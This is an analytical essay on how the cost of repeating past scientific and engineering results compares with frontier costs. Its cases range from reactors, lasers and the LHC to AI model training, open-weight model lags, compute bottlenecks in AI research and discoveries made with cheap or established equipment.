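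The lag is much longer when repeat costs rise. French costs rose by 5 to 6 per cent a year until 1990. If repeat costs in some field rose at 6 per cent a year (λ = −0.06) while frontier costs grew at 10 per cent, a lab with a budget of one thousandth of the frontier cost would be 173 years behind, compared with 69 years if repeat costs were flat. If both costs rose at the same rate, waiting would never make the frontier result affordable for that lab.

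### Machines without a production run

France built its largest type of reactor several times, but the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, is the only machine of its kind. There are too few likely buyers for a manufacturer to set up a production line. Grubler argued that there are few ways to cut the cost of large, complex projects of this sort except by making each unit bigger, and in power stations the added complexity eventually cancelled that saving.

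The parts for a second LHC could cost less than the first set, because the machine has 1,232 main bending magnets, enough for their manufacturers to learn a good deal. If one company made them all and the average cost per magnet fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number made, two sets would cost 1.6 times as much as one, so the second set would cost 60 per cent as much as the first. But if magnets accounted for half the cost of the machine, this saving would lower the total cost of the second machine by only 20 per cent.

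The manufacturer would also have to remember how to make the magnets. If it lost experience as fast as Lockheed did, it would retain less than 1 per cent after a ten-year gap between orders. It would presumably retain more if it had good records and its original tools, but specialised tools are expensive to store for a customer who may never return.

The original price can also understate the cost of a repeat when the first project reused something already built. CERN put the LHC in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug in the 1980s for an earlier collider. Anyone building a copy elsewhere would have to pay for a new tunnel, and experience with making magnets would not lower the cost of digging it.

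Hospitals use thousands of smaller accelerators to treat cancer, so manufacturers can improve one model over many sales. Koomey and colleagues drew a similar contrast between reactors, whose builders sought savings from larger units, and solar panels, which got cheaper through mass production. Repeating a past result is more likely to become cheap if a small version of the machine is useful to many people.

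### What a capable AI could change

None of these studies involved an AI, so any estimate of what an AI could do about these obstacles is an inference. Reliance on tacit knowledge looks the easiest to reduce. Laboratory notebooks, photographs and purchase orders often contain details that published papers leave out, and an AI could compare these records across many working and failed machines. Someone studying a single working TEA laser might overlook the transformer, but comparing twenty lasers could show that inductance mattered, if somebody had recorded which transformer each one used.

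Where the records leave out a necessary detail, the AI would have to experiment. The banister-rail electrodes show that a few rough attempts can sometimes work better than careful instructions. Whether this is practical depends on what each attempt costs. At £200 each, an AI that needs 10 attempts where people would need 100 saves £18,000. But if each attempt requires a new reactor, even 10 are too expensive, unless a simulation or a small model can replace most of them.

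Testing also takes time, and better reasoning can save only some of it. One scientist told Collins that large TEA lasers worked unpredictably, perhaps one day in five. If each day is independent, a good laser has a 33 per cent chance of failing five days in a row. A builder would have to see a laser fail 14 days in a row to be 95 per cent confident that something was wrong. An AI might find the cause of the unreliability sooner, or test several lasers at once, but it would still need working equipment and a person or robot to operate it.

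An AI could also get help from people with the skill, as the British laboratories did. If it had money, it could hire retired specialists or an experienced company. This would not help if the last specialists had died or refused to take part.

An AI might reduce organisational forgetting too. It could keep a detailed record of how workers built each aircraft and use that record to train their replacements. If turnover caused most of Lockheed's losses, better training might have prevented a good part of them. Manual skill would still take practice, except where robots did the work and the AI could copy their programs to new machines.

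An AI could help a reactor project most by planning construction well and advising against unnecessary redesigns, which were expensive in France. It could not exempt the project from safety rules or stop interest from accruing while concrete set. The builder would also need the authority to keep the design fixed. France's engineers had proven designs but changed them anyway for commercial and national reasons.

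A closed supply chain is harder to replace, because making a part takes equipment and materials as well as exact knowledge of how the factory made it. Once a company has scrapped an old chip line, for example, someone has to find or build the machines, install them and get them working reliably before they can produce a good wafer. An AI could shorten the design work and perhaps the period of adjustment, but someone would still have to obtain the equipment and materials. Redesigning the product around parts that are still on sale would often be better, though the new version would need its own tests and lose some of the saving from copying a design already known to work.

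## Does the pattern hold for AI models and research on them?

Repeating a reactor or an old chip line means building it again. An AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Researchers publish many of their methods, and cloud companies rent out training chips by the hour. Repeat costs should therefore fall quickly in AI if they do in any field.

### Training the newest model and an old one

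The cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The computation in a frontier training run grows fivefold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 1.49-fold, which together imply that the cost grows about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

Training costs used to grow more slowly. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that costs rose 2.4-fold a year for models released from late 2015 to 2023. They estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in electricity and lost hardware value. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, but OpenAI could use it for other work afterwards. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average,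 so a group that rents pays more for each run but does not have to buy the hardware.

The $40 million also excludes the experiments and failed attempts involved in developing the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that these, together with fine-tuning, bring the total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost.

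By one estimate, the cost of matching GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By January 2026 Karpathy could train a model with a higher score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, for $73, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The number of chip-hours fell about 220-fold because chips got faster and methods improved, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3.

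The $73 covers only the run. Karpathy used improvements that many programmers had worked out over several years, often by competing to train a small model as fast as possible. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and one model is not enough evidence for a general rate.

At these rates, a frontier run will cost 43 times as much in three years as it does now, and repeating a given old result will cost one-sixteenth as much.

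### The price of an answer

The two trends are just as far apart for the cost of running a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied what it cost between April 2024 and November 2025 to run three benchmarks, or standard tests, covering difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics and software repairs. For each model, they multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time.

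That price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models tend to be larger, and many write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls to a fifth but the newest model uses 50 times as many tokens, its answers cost ten times as much.

The fall in price varied widely with the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The estimate for software repairs is also uncertain because it is based on 21 price points. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were worse value than their predecessors, prices fell only a little over half as fast. The headline rate therefore applies to a buyer who always switches to the best offer.

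Better methods alone cut costs about threefold each year. The rest of the saving depends on cheaper chips and on competition lowering sellers' margins, which, as with lasers, can fall only so far.

Some of the progress at the frontier came from spending more. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast with the cost of running the test held constant. This fits Rescher's idea that each advance needs more expensive equipment, although spending made much less difference on the other two tests.

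### Catch-up progress

Prices depend on chips and competition as well as methods. Catch-up progress, a narrower measure, is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a level that an earlier model already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the newest models that comes from better methods, for a given amount of computation. Catching up is often easier than improving the newest models.

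One way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a score and list the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach that score. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (an average of ten benchmarks), the median fall is about 16-fold a year. An average that excludes the highest scores, which few models have reached, is about 57-fold a year. Earlier research found a fall of only about threefold a year, but it used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

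The results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither average is very reliable. The 30,000-fold figure comes from a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using an unusually large amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less, but training had not become that much more efficient in a week. Without Grok 3, the estimated fall at that score is still about 3,000-fold a year, based on only a few months of data.

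In Epoch AI's table of models, the fall in computation depends heavily on which earlier model is the starting point. Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, took about a ninetieth of the computation of Grok 4, a July 2025 model that scored slightly lower. It took about an eleventh of the computation of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored slightly higher. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, because their developers have not published them. Even if they are right, the comparison with GPT-5 is the better measure of how quickly followers catch up with an efficient leader.

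Several biases probably make catch-up look faster than it is. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also use more computation after training, so a company can save computation in training and use some of it on every answer instead, but the method counts only the saving. The data also leave out some efficient models because nobody has estimated their training computation, which makes catch-up look slower. Sixteenfold a year is a reasonable central figure, but the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

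### Why the leader also gains

Falling costs help small developers but don't necessarily help them overtake larger ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify 93 per cent of a standard set of images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach, for large budgets as well as small ones.

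Suppose performance rises by 10 points whenever a developer spends ten times as much. A company with $1 billion scores 90, and a laboratory with $1 million scores 60. Then everyone's training becomes ten times more efficient. The laboratory scores 70, which would have cost it $10 million before, but the company scores 100 and is still 30 points ahead. If the company also increases its spending 3.5-fold a year while the laboratory's budget stays fixed, its lead grows by about 5 points a year.

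This is why Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as old ones spread. Their model is conceptual and does not measure how steeply performance rises with spending. They also start by assuming that everyone gets the same improvements, but leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which would widen the gap.

Small developers benefit most from falling costs in work where a model can be good enough, because a larger developer's lead matters less there. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a bigger one. In direct competition, however, a small lead can be worth a lot. A trading program that is slightly better than its rivals might take most of the profit.

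### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

A small group can avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 14 points a year, so the four-month figure may somewhat understate the lag.

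The lag is longer in some specific skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, the leading open-weight model for cyber skills in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed models. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of interpreting photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

Government testers found similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can leave a wide gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable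 than the best closed American models.

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but smaller ones can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that these smaller models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with about 30 billion parameters, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may be further behind in practical use.

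| What is compared with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability (2026) | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber skills (AISI, 2026) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly (September 2026) | About 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card (August 2025) | 6–12 months |

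Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly explains these short lags. The stronger model writes worked solutions to many problems, and the follower's model learns to produce similar ones. This saves the follower much of the expense of finding out what good training examples look like. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its large R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's data, this version scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own version had scored 47 per cent four months earlier.

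Distillation only works once somebody has trained the stronger model, so it shortens the lag without reducing the cost of reaching the frontier. It can also make a follower dependent on the leader. A company that sells access to its model can block customers who collect outputs for training, though it may find them hard to identify. If the leader keeps its best model private, nobody outside the company can distil it.

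### What the lag formula predicts

These lags can be compared with the ones that the formula gives for a developer who trains a model from scratch. Frontier costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so g is ln 3.5, or 1.25. If repeat costs fall 2.5-fold a year, as they did for GPT-2, λ is 0.92. If computation needs fall 16-fold a year and the computation itself gets 1.49 times cheaper, repeat costs fall about 24-fold and λ is 3.17. For a budget of one thousandth of the frontier, the lags are:

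6.91 / (1.25 + 0.92) ≈ 3.2 years

6.91 / (1.25 + 3.17) ≈ 1.6 years

The estimates of λ differ more than threefold, but the lags differ only twofold because frontier costs are rising so fast. Even if repeat costs did not fall at all, a developer with a thousandth of the budget would be only about five and a half years behind.

| Yearly fall in repeat cost | Lag with a tenth of the frontier budget | Lag with a thousandth | Yearly growth of the lag if the budget stays fixed |
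|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 13 months | 3.2 years | 7 months |
| 24-fold | 6 months | 1.6 years | 3 months |

The measured lags are mostly four to seven months, which is much shorter than the prediction for a thousandth of the budget but close to the prediction for a tenth of the budget at the faster rate. A tenth is plausible because the leading open-weight models come from well-funded companies. Kimi K2.5 used an estimated tenth or so of GPT-5's computation, although the companies' chip prices and staff costs may differ.

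A person who downloads a model benefits from what the company spent to train it. If a frontier run costs $1 billion, a round figure for illustration, a budget of $2,500 is 1/400,000 of that. By the formula, someone training a model on that budget would be between three and six years behind the frontier. If they buy a graphics card and download a model instead, they may be less than a year behind.

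This short lag depends on companies continuing to give their models away. If they stopped, models already on people's computers would still work, but the lag would grow by a month every month until someone published a better model. Small groups would eventually have to train their own, with the much longer lags shown in the table.

### Does AI research need frontier-scale runs?

Repeating a model is different from finding out how to make a better one, which takes experiments. If AI systems take over much of the thinking in AI research, the chips for testing their ideas could become the scarce resource. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computation. They combined research computation, K, and researchers' labour, L, into a measure of research effort:

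F = (γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets the weight of computation, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour and computation can replace each other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce computation with more or better thinking, but if it is below 1, scarce computation limits what any amount of thinking can achieve. The table shows how research effort changes from a starting value of 1 when labour increases and computation stays fixed, with labour and computation weighted equally.

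| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, effort can never quite reach 2, however many researchers the laboratory adds. Whitfill and Wu used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how each company's computation per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests labour can easily replace computation.

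They then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments near the size of the newest models a company could run rather than its raw computation. This gave a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

The same spending history can support opposite conclusions about whether computation can replace labour in AI research. Suppose that wages stay level, computation becomes ten times cheaper, frontier models become a hundred times larger, and a company spends a growing share of its research budget on computation. If research depends on the raw amount of computation, the company has shifted its spending towards something that became cheaper, which suggests that it can easily replace labour with computation. If research depends instead on frontier-sized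 experiments, the price of each one has risen tenfold, and the company is spending more on them anyway, presumably because it has no good substitute.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Nobody outside the companies knew how much computation went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what went to training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixed the number of possible frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that their estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently.

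Later theoretical work has not resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in AI research, but leaves the limits from experimental computation to future research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that thinking can probably replace computation more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields would suggest. Forethought also interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* They thought computation would probably be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but that AI could learn much more from each experiment. They suggested progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

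### Improvements that appear only at scale

A laboratory that can predict the behaviour of a large model from a small one needs fewer frontier runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size predict full-size results reliably, it can run a thousand of them with the computation needed for one large experiment. Whitfill and Wu treated the reliability of such predictions as fixed. If AI became better than people at predicting from small experiments, the shortage of computation would matter less than their lower estimate suggests.

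However, some improvements are hard to see in a small model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two of the most important changes in language models improved efficiency more at larger scales. One was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind most current language models. The other was a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. Frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' gains from better methods were closer to their gains from better hardware.

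The fall in GPT-2's cost is consistent with this. If better chips made computation 1.49 times cheaper each year, better methods account for only a 1.7-fold yearly improvement, far less than the 16-fold estimate of catch-up progress. The two figures do not measure the same thing, though, because the 16-fold estimate is for recent models and includes gains from reasoning and other later stages of training that GPT-2 never had.

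*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula for an extreme case of improvements that need scale. If A is the quality of the methods and T the training computation, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

With A at 1,000 and T at 100, capability is 100 × 100, or 10,000. Better methods make no difference, because the developer lacks the computation to make full use of the methods it already has. If T rises to 1,000, capability becomes a million. In such a world, an AI confined to cheap equipment could invent much better methods but would gain nothing from them until it obtained more chips.

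The same paper suggests a reason to doubt that AI research has to work this way. Companies were rapidly increasing their computation, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that would work well in larger models. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might have found more improvements that help small models. The history cannot show how many such improvements exist, because the best-funded researchers had little reason to look for them.

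### Choosing experiments well

A researcher can also save computation by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

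They rated each model by how much computation it needed to match an expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including chip time and the other AI systems, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

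The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are therefore improving much faster at reaching an expert's result cheaply than at surpassing it, which is similar to the difference between the cost of repeating past experiments and the cost of frontier ones.

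The models mostly combined known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a new component. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. But the human experts did not invent anything new on these problems, so the result may be due as much to the problems as to the models.

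The models also had weaknesses that could waste computation on a larger project. The strongest human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. When the scoring method was withheld on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. Real research seldom comes with a quick and accurate score, so the lower figure may be more representative of it.

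Opus 5.0 seemed to use computation 1.38 times as efficiently when instructed to keep reasoning while experiments ran, but the total cost was 53 per cent higher. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so efficiency may not have improved at all. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour and few chips might accept the extra cost, while one that could rent more chips might not.

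TasteVal does not test the choice of which problem to work on, a choice on which even experts often disagree. For Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, AI safety researchers chose the more promising proposal from each of a set of pairs. Other researchers agree with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure measures agreement, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded.

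If a 2.3-fold saving applied to the whole cost of repeating a frontier model, it would shorten a small developer's lag by two to five months, depending on how fast repeat costs are already falling. A multiplier that kept doubling every three months would grow 16-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for frontier training costs. But every TasteVal experiment ran on a single chip, so the benchmark cannot show whether good judgement saves as much on improvements that appear only in very large models.

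## Can new discoveries be made with established equipment?

Someone with a new idea for training AI models can usually try a small version of it on a rented chip. Physicists and biologists may have fewer chances like this if Rescher was right about discovery saturation, the point at which equipment of a given level has already produced its major findings in a problem area.

Rescher's argument assumes not only that science depends on data, but also that any instrument can reach only certain conditions and detect only effects above a certain size. He borrowed the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman who never catches fish smaller than two inches because his net has a two-inch mesh. Rescher also assumed that only a limited number of major findings lie within an instrument's reach. This limit matters in practice only if researchers make those findings fairly quickly, since otherwise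 an old instrument could stay productive for centuries.

Many discoveries may still be possible with established equipment. Eddington's fishing net, which can't catch fish smaller than its mesh, illustrates why some discoveries need better equipment, but there may be plenty left that the old equipment can detect. How many depends on how thoroughly people have already searched, and the history of past discoveries gives some idea of that.

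### How soon discoveries follow a new instrument

In *Physicists and astronomy* (1981), the astronomer Martin Harwit summarised the research for his book *Cosmic Discovery*. He listed 43 phenomena that most astronomers would count as the main ones in the universe, from planets to gamma-ray bursts, and worked out how old the necessary technology was when each was discovered. Most of those discovered between 1954 and 1979 were found within five years of a new technique's arrival in astronomy, and none were found with instruments more than 25 years old.

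Harwit concluded that a new instrument soon stops yielding discoveries, although it remains useful for studying known phenomena. Further discoveries usually require sensitivity or resolution orders of magnitude better. In the early 1960s, radio telescopes that could pick out details about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) across led to the discovery of quasars, extremely bright and distant objects. Around 1971, astronomers using instruments about a thousand times sharper found that parts of some quasars appear to fly apart faster than light, which more work with the earlier telescopes would not have revealed.

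Only 14 of Harwit's 43 phenomena date from 1954 to 1979, so the sample is small. Astronomers also tend to move to better instruments as soon as they can. If hardly anybody is using an old telescope, it will produce few discoveries, even if there is much left to find with it.

Some of the techniques were new to astronomy but already established in other fields. In 1864 William Huggins attached a spectroscope, which splits light into its colours, to a telescope in his private observatory and discovered that some nebulae are clouds of glowing gas. Two German scientists had recently used spectroscopes to identify chemicals. Shortly after the Second World War, a British group used radar technology to discover a strong radio source outside our galaxy. American satellites built to detect nuclear tests later picked up gamma-ray bursts. Harwit found that physicists were less than a third of the astronomical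 workforce but made about two-thirds of the major post-war discoveries.

In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics examined 761 discoveries from across the sciences: the 533 that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. About 94 per cent relied on observation and 75 per cent on experiments. Only 6 per cent used neither; one of these was Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes in 1965. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, gave ideas a larger share, counting six or seven scientific revolutions in 500 years that came from new concepts and about twenty from new tools.

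Krauss also found that every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument. However, Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods, so a proof on paper qualifies. The finding is therefore not strong support for Rescher, because it does not show that discoveries need new hardware.

Krauss's work on timing is more relevant. In a 2026 book, he put the average gap between a new tool and the discovery it made possible at 30 years in the nineteenth century, 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which covers over 750 major discoveries, found that scientists reported a moment of luck in about one in six. These lucky discoveries also came soon after a new tool, and other researchers could have made them with the same tool.

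The gap between a tool and a discovery depends on which tool one counts from. Most research uses many tools, old and new, and counting from the newest gives a short gap even if the older ones contributed more. AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs* reports another of Krauss's results, that 51 per cent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. The other 49 per cent took longer, and by then many laboratories might have owned the tool.

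Inventions show a similar pattern. An analysis quoted by (Roughly) Daily estimated when each of 60 inventions since 1900 first became feasible, and found that three-quarters appeared within ten years of that date. This suggests that people now leave few good opportunities unused for long. But the list could include only ideas that somebody eventually had, so it can't show how many feasible inventions nobody has thought of yet.

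### Cheap first versions

Even if old instruments stop producing discoveries, their replacements need not be expensive. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) traced the origins of ten methods and instruments that led to many later Nobel-winning discoveries, and found that their inventors mostly worked alone or in pairs on small budgets.

| Tool | Year | Cost of the first version (2025 prices) |
|---|---|---|
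| Particle accelerator | 1929 | $467 |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | $2,800 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer | 1946 | $7,379 |
| Maser, forerunner of the laser | 1954 | $5,944 |
| PCR, a method of copying DNA | 1985 | A few hundred dollars |

These figures seem to cover little more than materials. They leave out salaries, laboratories and other people's failed attempts at the same problems, so they are closer to the cost of a first success than of a whole programme. Nine of the ten tools also date from before 1955, though newer ones have had less time to lead to several Nobel Prizes.

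The accelerator started out cheap, but Ernest Lawrence's larger versions cost about $47,000 in 2025 prices, and its descendants now cost billions. This is the escalation Rescher described, but it happened within one type of instrument, and each new type could start out cheap again. Rescher conceded that costs need not rise if researchers can keep moving into unexplored areas, and the cheap tools in Krauss's list show that they sometimes could.

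Scientists are putting more effort into new methods. In *The rise of methods-driven science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) found that methods papers rose from 20 per cent of natural science papers in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. But many of the new methods may be expensive or of little use.

### Connections that nobody had made

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made a medical discovery in 1986 by reading published papers. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that narrow too readily. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil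 might help people with Raynaud's.

Researchers tested the idea with capsules and cold water in a double-blind trial published in 1989, giving fish oil or a placebo to 32 people with the syndrome. Among those without an underlying disease, fish oil raised the typical time before an attack in the cold from about 31 minutes to about 47. It did not help those with an underlying disease.

Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, in Works in Progress, uses the phrase for published results that remain largely unknown. The article also describes papers that attracted little notice for decades and then became highly cited. Scientists had not understood some of the ideas in these papers and had lacked the technology to test others. The latter cases support Rescher, since the ideas were useless until better equipment arrived.

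Computers can search for these connections much faster than Swanson could. Backreaction's *Automated discovery* (2019) describes a program that learned how words relate to each other in old abstracts and then picked 50 materials likely to turn heat into electricity. Over the next five years, scientists were eight times as likely to study the selected materials for this purpose as other unstudied ones chosen at random. The program was good at predicting what scientists would find worth studying, but this doesn't show that the materials work.

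Most connections between topics are worthless. A literature with 10,000 topics contains about 50 million possible pairs, and somebody has to choose the few worth testing. Swanson's pair was a good choice because several separate effects of fish oil matched several features of the disease and a trial was cheap.

### New findings in old data

Scientists sometimes collect the evidence for a discovery years before anyone recognises it. In 1961 an engineer at Bell Laboratories measured about two degrees more noise in a radio antenna than he could account for. Two years later another system showed a similar excess. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson measured the excess carefully enough to rule out faults in the equipment, and physicists at Princeton explained it as radiation left over from the beginning of the universe. Harwit notes that the Princeton group did not know theorists had predicted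 this radiation more than a decade earlier.

Astronomers now routinely reuse old observations. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the Hubble telescope's science programme, counts the papers that use Hubble data. Since the mid-2000s, papers based on archived observations have generally outnumbered those by the teams that requested the observations. But the number of papers is a poor measure of major discoveries, and much archival work examines phenomena that astronomers already knew about.

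Some archival searches have found things that the original observers missed. In 2008 astronomers announced images of three planets around a star called HR 8799. A year later, another team used a newer method of removing the star's glare to find the outermost planet in pictures that Hubble had taken in 1998. But the team knew where to look because astronomers had already found the planet with more recent telescopes.

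The first fast radio burst is a better counterexample to saturation, because nobody knew such things existed. In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues were searching recordings from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia when they found a pulse that lasted a few thousandths of a second and seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. The telescope, in use since 1961, had recorded the pulse in 2001. But its receiver was only a few years old at the time, so the discovery still fits Harwit's finding that new phenomena come from fairly recent technology.

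In an article that draws on Harwit's work, Astronomy (2005) suggested that the volume of data from large sky surveys might itself become a tool of discovery. Rescher counts the volume of data that researchers can process among the things that raise equipment to a new level, so by his definition a faster computer searching old recordings is new equipment. But computing usually gets cheaper, so researchers might reach the next level without spending more than before, which would weaken his argument about cost.

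### Adhesive tape and a single electron

In 2004 Andre Geim, Konstantin Novoselov and colleagues at the University of Manchester isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling layers off graphite with adhesive tape. They pressed the flakes onto an oxidised silicon wafer and looked for the thinnest with an ordinary optical microscope. A single layer is visible only because of the way light reflects from the oxide. It shows up faintly when the oxide is 300 nanometres thick but can disappear at 315.

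The discovery of graphene was significant enough to win Geim and Novoselov the Nobel Prize in 2010, yet the tape, graphite and microscopes their team used had been available for decades, and the semiconductor industry already made suitable wafers in large numbers. Many university physics departments had the other equipment the team needed, which was used to attach electrical contacts to the flakes and measure them. Some of graphene's stranger properties, however, are easiest to observe in strong magnetic fields and at very low temperatures.

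Small experiments can also test fundamental physics, though not with ordinary equipment. One example is the measurement of the electron's magnetic moment, its strength as a magnet. Physicists express this as a number, g, which is about 2.0023. The Standard Model, their current theory of particles, predicts the value of g, and unknown particles could shift it very slightly. *An apology for the simple and small* (Huggett and Schneider, 2025) describes how a Harvard team measured g in 2006 with apparatus the size of a small car.

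The team kept a single electron in a trap about a centimetre across, in a near-perfect vacuum close to absolute zero, sometimes for months. A magnetic field made the electron move in a circle, and quantum mechanics allowed it only certain energies. The team sent in microwaves and recorded which frequencies made the electron jump between energies. The ratio between two of the energy gaps gives g. The uncertainty fell from 8 parts in 10 trillion in 2006 to 1 part in 10 trillion by 2023.

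Physicists infer from such measurements that if the electron has any size, its radius is less than 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a thousandth of a proton's. They use particle colliders to investigate the same question at far higher energies. Huggett and Schneider also discuss a proposed tabletop experiment that could show whether gravity follows quantum rules. Many physicists expected that answering this question would take far more energy than any accelerator can supply. Nobody has yet managed to carry out the experiment.

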